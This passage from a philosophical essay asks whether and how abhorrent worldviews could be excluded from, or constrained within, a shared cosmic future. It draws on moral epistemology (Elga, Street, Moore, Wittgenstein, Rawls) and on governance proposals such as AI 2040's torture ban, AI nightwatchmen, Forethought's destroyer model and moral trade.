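The rivals furthest from us therefore weaken our certainty the least. They are also the ones we most want to exclude, so the first half of the dilemma loses most of its force. But this should worry anyone who agrees with Forethought that the correct ethical view would probably strike most people as weird. Supporters of that view would disagree with us about nearly everything, and by Elga's reasoning we would take their disagreement as confirmation that we were right.

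### Evidence of incompetence

Ann's low opinion of Beth comes from Ann's views about souls and rights. Beth can judge Ann the same way, and neither will persuade the other. Calling people who deny the moral fixed points conceptually deficient has the same weakness if their denial is the main evidence for the deficiency.

Feeling sure of one's own reasoning is also weak evidence of being right. Gibbard (2007) describes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that people mostly jump to moral conclusions through emotional intuitions but are firmly convinced that sound reasoning supports them. If Haidt is right, mistaken people have that conviction about as often as people who are correct.

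Better evidence would be something both sides could recognise as a source of error before they knew whom it counted against. Elga imagines a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. If you were 80% confident beforehand that she would be at fault in any disagreement on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is at fault when one occurs. You can tell that the day is hot without having an opinion on the disputed question.

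In moral disputes, money is the obvious equivalent of hot weather. Nearly everyone expects people to judge badly when their income depends on the answer, and many of slavery's American defenders owned slaves or lived among those who did. A factual mistake also counts against an opinion that depends on it, as Aristotle's view of slavery depended on his belief that some people can't deliberate. So does finding that someone has never listened to the people his opinion affects, or that he would not accept his own rule in their place. If people who learn more about a practice nearly always change their minds in the same direction, that is informative too.

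Evidence of this sort works well against Fitzhugh because his account of slavery was so selective. It works less well against a retributivist who has read every convict's file, stands to gain nothing and says that he too should suffer endless torment if he deserved it. We can still think him wrong, but we'd be relying on our moral views.

The same tests apply to the people making the allocation. Excluding a rival leaves more for everyone else, so they have a financial motive to find rivals incompetent. A neutral observer would have reason to discount their confidence, perhaps as much as a slaveholder's.

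### The ideally coherent Caligula

The ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary opponent named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, would pass all the tests for factual error and inconsistency. He tortures people for fun, knows exactly what his victims feel, and values nothing that conflicts with his cruelty. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces the example to a 1999 article by Allan Gibbard.

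Caligula is a problem for Sharon Street, who thinks things are valuable because we value them. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains her view with two simple organisms, one that values only its survival and one that values only its death. If both come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason to avoid it and the second has a reason to eat it. Neither organism's basic value is mistaken, because on her view there is no outside standard to judge it by. A creature can go wrong only by its own standards, for instance by not knowing that the plant is poisonous or by holding a value that conflicts with its other values. Since Caligula makes no such mistake, Street has to accept that he has a reason to torture.

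The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin found any such conclusion intolerable. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), he attacks the idea that even our most confident convictions are just conventions or ideology. John Danaher's *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog series on Street's reply to Dworkin, sets out the alternatives. Some followers of Kant think Caligula could not exist, because anyone who values anything is committed to respecting human dignity. Dworkin's fellow realists, who think moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone values, believe Caligula could exist but would be wrong.

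According to Danaher, Street gives four answers. No actual human being is likely to be as coherent as the imagined Caligula. If we imagined him in full detail, it would seem less shocking that he has a reason to torture. His reasons aren't ours, so we can still condemn him. We would also be entitled to stop him.

The last answer matters most for exclusion. If Street is right, the authorities could deny Caligula a galaxy based on their own values, without showing that he had made a mistake. His disagreement also wouldn't be evidence that they were mistaken, since there would be no independent truth for him to have noticed. The dilemma's first half would then not apply to him. But he could justify excluding them in the same way if he were in charge. Carla Bagnoli objects that a view like Street's can't make sense of moral judgments that claim authority over everyone. Barros (2019), in *Constructing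 Ourselves as Moral Agents*, thinks Street's approach can cope with Caligula, especially if the same moral claim can be true from one standpoint and false from another.

Street also uses Caligula against realists. She argues that if there is an independent moral truth, having the right values is like holding the winning ticket in a lottery. Caligula might hold it, or somebody who lives to count blades of grass, and we probably don't. Richard Chappell replies in a blog post, *Moral lottery* (2011), that we give every ticket the same chance because we know how lotteries work, and nothing similar requires us to give Caligula's values the same chance of being correct as ours. That seems right, but presumably we give his values a lower chance because cruelty seems wrong to us, so we are again judging an opponent by our own moral views.

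If Caligula is merely possible, he is little threat to our certainty. We can imagine a consistent person who denies almost anything, including that the Earth is old, and if imaginary dissent counted as much as real dissent, we could be sure of nothing. A judgment against him also wouldn't exclude anyone, because an imaginary man has no claim on resources. But he does show that coherence and full information may not be enough to make a person decent.

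A brilliant Caligula could also become real. According to the orthogonality thesis, a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the dispute with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Someone who thinks this is plainly irrational may expect a very intelligent mind to notice that, and to notice that cruelty is irrational too. If that is right, a brilliant Caligula would reform. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, somebody could build one, and a judgment against torture for fun would then exclude an opponent as competent as anyone could be.

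### Moore's reply

People who remain certain in the face of Caligula can appeal to G. E. Moore, who was surer that he was holding a pencil than of any argument against it. Dworkin objects to Street in the same way. He argues that torture for fun is wrong whatever anybody values, that this would not be so if Street's theory were true, and that the theory is therefore false. A defender of Street can reverse the argument and reject the claim about torture, but the Moorean replies that this claim is more certain than anything Street could offer against it.

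Suppose a theory rests on three independent premises and someone gives each a credence of 90%. The chance that all three are true is then 0.9³, or about 73%. If he is also 99.9% sure of a moral judgment that the theory contradicts, his credences are incoherent, because he can give the theory at most 0.1%. He has to give something up, and a Moorean gives up one of the premises.

Tristram McPherson argued in 2009 that arguments like this are weaker in ethics than in Moore's own cases, because Moore's confidence rests partly on indirect evidence (roughly, evidence about which of our beliefs and methods deserve trust), which gives moral beliefs less support. Someone who thinks he has no hands will have trouble explaining how he ate his lunch, but someone who thinks nothing is morally wrong can explain that easily and can probably also explain why other people believe in wrongness.

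A Moorean argument also responds to a philosophical theory, and many rivals don't hold one. The retributivist may be more certain that a child's murderer deserves endless torment than he is of any argument for mercy. He can use Moore's reply just as we can. The reply helps a person decide whether to keep a conviction when a clever argument counts against it, but an onlooker can't use it to tell which of two opposite convictions to trust.

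Disagreement affects some judgments more than others. Almost nobody finds it obvious that torture for fun is permissible, so a Moorean who condemns it has few opponents to explain away. But a sizeable minority in the survey about endless punishment endorsed such punishment. Unless we have independent reason to distrust these people, 99% confidence that building a hell is wrong looks too high.

Gibbard doubts that moral confidence is a response to moral facts. According to a review of his book *Reconciling Our Aims* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he rejects the idea of an inner eye that sees such facts. On his view, to have the intuition that suffering matters is to give it weight confidently when planning what to do. If he is right, it is unclear what we mean by being 99% sure. The threshold for exclusion applies to the chance that a rival's worldview is abhorrent, not to how firmly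 we have resolved to oppose it, which could be as firm in a fanatic as in anyone else.

### Certainties that nobody argues for

In the notes that became *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein criticised Moore for saying that he *knew* he had hands. Wittgenstein thought some certainties are like the hinges on which a door turns. We don't reach them by weighing evidence, and we couldn't investigate anything without taking them for granted.

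The philosopher Nigel Pleasants has argued that morality has hinges too. His main example is that it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens nobody. People rarely say this, and they don't learn it from an argument. They show their certainty by being horrified at a murder and by not even considering killing a neighbour who annoys them. Any reason we give for it, such as that death deprives the victim of a future, is no more certain than the judgment it is meant to support. Someone who sincerely doubted that judgment would strike us as disturbed rather than mistaken.

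This describes well how most people live, and it explains how a judgment can be certain without being true by definition. But critics doubt that moral certainty is like the certainty that one has hands. Robert Brice, in a 2013 reply to Pleasants, denied that moral certainties play the same foundational role as empirical ones. People can't organise a society while doubting that they have hands, but many have organised one while killing outsiders who threatened nobody. Himmler's officers took part in such killing, though they, like most people, presumably didn't consider killing their neighbours in Munich.

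Even if Pleasants is right, a hinge can't serve as an exclusion criterion. For Wittgenstein, hinges lie beneath justification, so acting on one doesn't justify the act to anyone whose hinges are different. He expected people whose hinges conflict to call each other fools and heretics. "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", he wrote, giving the example of missionaries converting natives. The authorities could still exclude a rival on the basis of a hinge, as they could on Street's view, but their certainty would only explain the exclusion. It would not be evidence that they were right.

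### Winning an argument and winning a war

Slavery is the best test, because the judgment that it is wrong was once controversial and is now close to a hinge. Most people today have never weighed the arguments for and against slavery. The change was partly due to force. The American South gave up its slaves because it lost a war, and enslaved people in what is now Haiti freed themselves by fighting.

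Kelly has pointed out that whether anybody holds a particular view can be an accident of history, since an intolerant tyrant might kill everyone who held it. The survivors would all agree, but they would have no more reason for their opinion than before. Let *r* be how many times more likely today's agreement that slavery is wrong would be if slavery is wrong than if it isn't. Someone who starts out 90% sure that it is wrong has odds of 9 to 1, and learning that everyone now agrees with him changes them to 9*r* to 1. If the winning armies would have produced the same agreement whoever was right, *r* is 1 and he should stay at 90%. If people reached agreement through open debate, *r* might be 3, and he should be about 96% sure.

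Hundreds of thousands of people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and Parliament later voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, paying the owners £20 million. Debate alone probably doesn't explain this. Pleasants has argued that good moral arguments against slavery had little effect until free labour offered a workable alternative. People find it easier to see that a practice is wrong when they no longer think they depend on it.

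Abolition may have made people agree without making them wiser, but it may also have removed a source of error. After 1865 no American's income depended on owning slaves, so people could discuss slavery with less at stake. The South's defeat also let more people be heard. The educated debate of the 1850s had left out nearly four million enslaved people, most of whom lived in states that had made it a crime to teach them to read. If anyone had counted their opinions, competent judges would never have been evenly split.

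Agreement that follows a victory adds little support, but the certainty can still be justified if the case would convince someone who ignored the result of the war. The case against slavery would convince such a person. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, published his account of it in 1845, sixteen years before the war began. Lincoln's remark that nobody volunteered to be a slave also predates the war. Both give grounds for discounting the opinions of slavery's defenders that don't depend on who won, and those grounds can support 99.9% confidence.

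Permanently excluding a worldview would produce agreement the way a tyrant does, by removing opponents. Once the worldview had no territory and few followers, later generations would find it more and more obvious that their ancestors were right to exclude it. They would believe this without any new evidence, and with few opponents left whose objections might prompt them to check.

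## Rules proposed for a shared cosmic future

Two proposals for governing space, both from the summer of 2026, would let groups keep their shares but require them to follow certain rules when using them, instead of permanently denying them any. The triviality objection still matters because a rule, like an exclusion criterion, is empty if everyone it was meant to stop can claim to be obeying it.

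### A ban on torture with open bounds

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a future that they recommend but don't predict. The American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, and delegates eventually negotiate a treaty on space. Everyone receives a claim to around a ten-billionth of space and can sell that claim. The rules forbid slavery and torture. A supplement on space governance gives more detail, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website lists it under "Speculative Analysis".

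Every person receives a share, so the sadists would receive shares too. There would be thousands of them, on the earlier guess of one in a million. They would keep what they own but have no right to torment anyone there.

The word "torture" doesn't mean "torture without good reason", so this ban looks stricter than the judgment that gratuitous torture is wrong. But the supplement acknowledges that finding the ban's precise bounds might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence). It asks what exactly counts as an experience that feels bad, and whether there are mitigating factors, such as the experience being necessary for a strongly positive life.

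The triviality objection arises again over mitigating factors. If the ban allows for none, it might forbid a painful operation on a child who would die without it. If it allows pain that is necessary for a good life, the sect that tortures dissenters can appeal to that exception, since it thinks the pain is necessary for an eternity of bliss. The exception would then make the ban trivial in the same way as the word "gratuitous".

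A commenter on *AI 2040* asked why the delegates in the story stop at torture and slavery. The commenter argued that AIs able to define those could probably solve most other important problems in philosophy with slightly more time, so the delegates could ask them what an ideal intergalactic civilisation looks like before negotiating the treaty. The commenter also found no account of how the AIs had become good at philosophy, and doubted that this ability comes automatically with intelligence.

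One of the scenario's authors largely agreed, saying that the AIs might well be able to solve nearly all these problems and that handing the problems over to them is basically the right move. The team still wanted to show in detail what solutions might look like. The author conceded that making AIs this competent may be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan relies largely on many people having access to AIs of roughly human ability for years before superintelligence, and hopefully making progress in that time.

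The commenter has the stronger argument. Deciding whether a good life can justify the agony in it requires settling much of the dispute between utilitarians and their critics, so AIs that could do it would probably have views on most other questions about exclusion. But negotiating first has a practical advantage. Delegates can sign a ban with undefined limits because each expects the limits to suit their own side. If AIs announced the limits beforehand, whoever lost would have less reason to sign. A judgment too vague to be useful for exclusion can therefore help get a treaty signed, though the disagreement returns when someone has to enforce it.

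Another reader doubted that religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics should receive large parts of the universe. A defender of the plan pointed to its rules against slavery and torture, and suggested adding a right to leave. The defender compared the arrangement to religious toleration, which has worked better than most alternatives people have tried, and expected dogmatic settlers to change their views within a few thousand years anyway. The commenter who had raised the question about philosophy replied that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others would copy them to prove their loyalty. If so, these sects won't moderate over time as many others have, and the rules that bind them at the start matter more.

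### A guard on every probe

The supplement mentions in passing that probes might carry AI nightwatchmen to protect property rights, and Forethought has developed the idea. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does nothing but protect people and their property. Each nightwatchman would be powerful enough to overcome anyone in the colony its probe founded, and no probe could leave that colony without a copy. The nightwatchmen would stop settlers from seizing other people's resources, risking the destruction of the universe or creating astronomical suffering.

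Seizure and destruction threaten other settlers, but suffering inside a remote colony may never affect an outsider. So the ban on astronomical suffering is the rule to compare with "gratuitous torture is wrong", and in one respect it is much harder to evade. "Astronomical" refers to the amount of suffering, whatever the reasons for it, so someone who tormented a galaxy full of convicts could not escape the ban by saying that they deserved it.

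The ban's weakness is that it permits a great deal. Forethought has in mind suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, which it says slaughters over 70 billion land animals a year. A sect that tortured a million dissenters would fall far below the limit. If the limit applied to each star system separately, a million systems could each torture a million people, a trillion victims in all, without any nightwatchman stepping in. Yet the ban could well forbid the utilitarian's star, with its 10²² miserable minds among many more happy ones.

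Forethought also worries about locking in a bad code. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral progress. Rogue groups would find ways around a narrow code, or rewrite one that is easy to change. Forethought's sketch of a code lets voters add prohibitions but leaves open how they would decide.

The nightwatchmen could fail. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are unprotected. With fifty independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Using many designs is worse if a single rogue colony could destroy the universe. It may be better for preventing torture, since a flaw in one design would expose the victims in only a fiftieth of the colonies. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless there were strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen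 would enforce only the narrow code.

### One destroyer among the powerholders

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a toy model to explore how many people should share power over the future. Some powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who pursue the correct values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. Rivals are just as ambitious but want to use the same galaxies for something incompatible. Easygoers care mostly about the Milky Way, so bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant galaxies. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value. Adding people helps at first, because a small group may contain no bodhisattvas.

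The essay then adds destroyers, any one of whom reduces the value of everything to zero, perhaps by setting off a physical process that wipes out the universe or a race that burns up most of the universe's resources. Its example assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. Its "wild guess" is that destroyers make up between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, with every order of magnitude in that range equally likely. The essay concludes that adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm after that.

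The table works out what these assumptions imply. Values are percentages of the best possible future.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Chance that nobody is a destroyer | Expected value with destroyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 91% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 69% | 34% |
| 1 million | 50% | 44% | 22% |
| 8 billion | 50% | Almost none | Almost nothing |

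Even at the lowest assumed rate, eight billion people would include about 80 destroyers. A plan that gives everyone a share, as *AI 2040* does, can therefore work only if no one person can ruin the rest. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that a single person could do so, partly because the others could demand verifiable commitments before letting a suspect leave the solar system. It also warns that the results depend heavily on guesses, and thinks the best number of powerholders is probably higher than the model's estimate.

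Excluding a destroyer needs no contested moral judgment, because a destroyer threatens everyone's share. Utilitarians, retributivists, sects and even sadists would lose their galaxies, so they can all agree to stop him for their own reasons. Hardly any other ground for exclusion is both as widely acceptable and certain to exclude somebody. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might disagree, since an empty universe contains no suffering. Excluding destroyers also does not protect the victims of a sadist who respects his neighbours' borders.

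A rule that excludes suspected destroyers is also easy to abuse. Among 10,000 equal powerholders, a destroyer would deprive the other 9,999 of their shares, while excluding an innocent person loses one share. By the earlier formula, exclusion requires a credence of 1/(1 + 9,999), or one in 10,000, that someone is a destroyer. At the top of Forethought's range, a person chosen at random already meets that standard. A majority could therefore exclude a rival on very slight suspicion, so it is safer to make destruction impossible for everyone than to exclude suspects.

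### Counting every preference

Another way to avoid judging between worldviews is to give weight to everyone's preferences and satisfy them as far as possible. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith argues that any decent agent gives other people's preferences some intrinsic weight. Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, gives them none. But Carlsmith thinks that a morality based only on satisfying preferences fails, particularly because some preferences are sadistic.

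Sadists scattered across the universe might all want someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see. If the victim's wish not to suffer counts for a million and each sadist's wish counts for one, a million and one sadists outweigh the victim. We could leave sadistic preferences out of the sum, but then we would be judging which preferences deserve to count, and adding up preferences was attractive because it seemed to make such judgments unnecessary.

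Carlsmith prefers tolerance with limits. A liberal society would let law-abiding people fill their garages with paperclips. It does stop parents from torturing their children at home, and Carlsmith expects the same limit to apply to digital minds on home computers. Outsiders may often cross someone's boundary because that person is violating someone else's inside it. Carlsmith therefore doesn't tolerate sadists who want private torture chambers or people who insist on owning suffering slaves. He says that drawing these lines probably requires specifically human values, and that liberalism isn't a fully "neutral arbiter". Under his approach, the authorities make fewer moral judgments, but they still have to make some.

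### Refusing those who won't reciprocate

The American philosopher John Rawls tried to base tolerance on fair cooperation. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he calls people reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them as long as others do. On this view, a society may restrain doctrines that reject such terms without first proving those doctrines false. Himmler clearly rejected them, since he told SS officers to be loyal to people of their own blood and to nobody else. A regime like his would break a treaty on space whenever that suited it, and its neighbours could refuse it a galaxy for that reason alone.

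But a rival who wants to build a hell could keep his promises, respect every border and torment only his own convicts. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls considers an intolerant sect and holds that others should restrict its freedom only when they reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. A sect two million light-years away that can't conquer anyone endangers neither, so by this standard others should not restrict its freedom.

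Reciprocity also protects only those who count as parties to the agreement. Slaveholders kept contracts with one another for centuries, and powerful groups could make a treaty that was fair to all of them while ignoring the minds they owned. Rawls avoids this within a democratic society by treating all its citizens as free and equal. But a slaveholder rejects that idea, so extending it to his slaves again relies on a substantive moral judgment.

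### Conditions that protect victims

Authorities that care about the victims can let a group keep its share and forbid it to torture anyone. This requires much less confidence than denial, because a mistake costs less. In the earlier example, admitting the sect forever risked 400 units of harm, and enforcement could prevent 95% of it, or 380 units. Suppose the ban would cost a decent sect 5 units, because it dislikes surveillance. The ban is then worth imposing if the credence that the sect is abhorrent is above

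5 / (5 + 380) ≈ 1.3%

Someone who thinks that torture for information is probably wrong, but is far from certain, can support a ban on this basis.

But conditions have to be enforced, and an enforcer that can search every computer for suffering minds can also search for dissidents. Forethought says nobody should trust any present government with such power, though it thinks secure AI systems with precisely limited tasks will probably become possible.

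The defender of *AI 2040* suggested a right to leave, which has the advantage that nobody would need to define torture. The sect's dissenters could decide for themselves and go. But a right without exceptions would let every prisoner go free, and an exception for deserved punishment would let someone who built a hell keep convicts in it. Servants designed to enjoy serving would never ask to leave, and neither would many people whom a sect had raised to fear everyone outside it. The defender conceded that a rule against brainwashing would be harder to define.

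### Exclusions that expire

An exclusion could also lapse after a fixed period, like the laws that Forethought recommends, or apply to only part of the resources. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scenario's supplement considers distributing 10% of space resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The critique is mainly about wealth, and objects that tradable claims would turn the fortunes people happen to hold when superintelligence arrives into permanent ownership of galaxies. But distributing resources in stages would also help with exclusion, because the authorities could admit a group they had doubts about to the first round, see how it treated people there, and still have 90% of the resources left to allocate.

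Gathering this evidence would mean letting people suffer in the first round. If the authorities kept the group out instead, the members voting on whether to readmit it might get to divide its resources among themselves if they voted no. Later rounds also give everyone a reason to build up power before they begin. According to the supplement, if bargaining power will decide how people divide the future, they will spend the arrival of superintelligence competing for power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. A commenter on the critique pointed out that a group could also claim more in later rounds by cloning its members.

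*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a temporary guard on Earth as the main part of a treaty between the United States and China to prevent an all-out race to superintelligence. One response was that the terms on which such a period ends depend on what happens if the parties can't agree. The same is true of an exclusion. If the group stays out until everyone consents to readmit it, its rivals can make a temporary ban permanent by withholding consent. An automatic end date gives the rivals a reason to negotiate, but unless someone acts in time, it also readmits a group that has proved abhorrent.

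### Paying for restraint

People who hate torture could also pay others to give it up, as a moral trade. Forethought expects that if most people cared little about digital minds, and treating them well was cheap, a minority who did care could buy them much better lives. Payment works less well with someone who wants to hurt others more than he wants anything the buyer can offer. A retributivist who thinks he has a duty to punish would regard the money as a bribe.

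Distance makes it hard to check that a seller has kept a bargain. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth, who agrees to run computers that produce bliss for Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, in exchange for Andy running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl could keep his side of the deal for two million years before he finds out. Nightwatchmen in both places could enforce the contract, though anyone who can install them everywhere may be able to ban torture without trading for it.

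The more serious weakness is extortion. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. Giving people resources in exchange for restraint encourages threats like hers. Satisfying the 8,000 sadists in the earlier guess would take 8,000 units of resources if each needed one. But if one person in a thousand is willing to pose as a sadist, eight million people will ask for resources, and some may torture somebody to be believed.

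Forethought worries that people with the correct moral view would be less inclined to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to those who do. If bads weigh much more than goods, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could wipe out most of the future's value. Forethought doesn't find it obvious that all rivals would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

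Such a system would have to distinguish extortion from an honest offer. Bob's payment is an ordinary moral trade if Alice would have mistreated the animals anyway, but she is extorting him if she plans to do it only because he will pay her to stop. She may behave the same way in both cases, so a court would need to know what she would have done if Bob hadn't cared. A ban on cruelty avoids that question, because nobody can demand payment for not doing something that a guard would prevent. But rivals who don't care about the animals have no reason to agree to a ban that protects the animals unless someone pays them.
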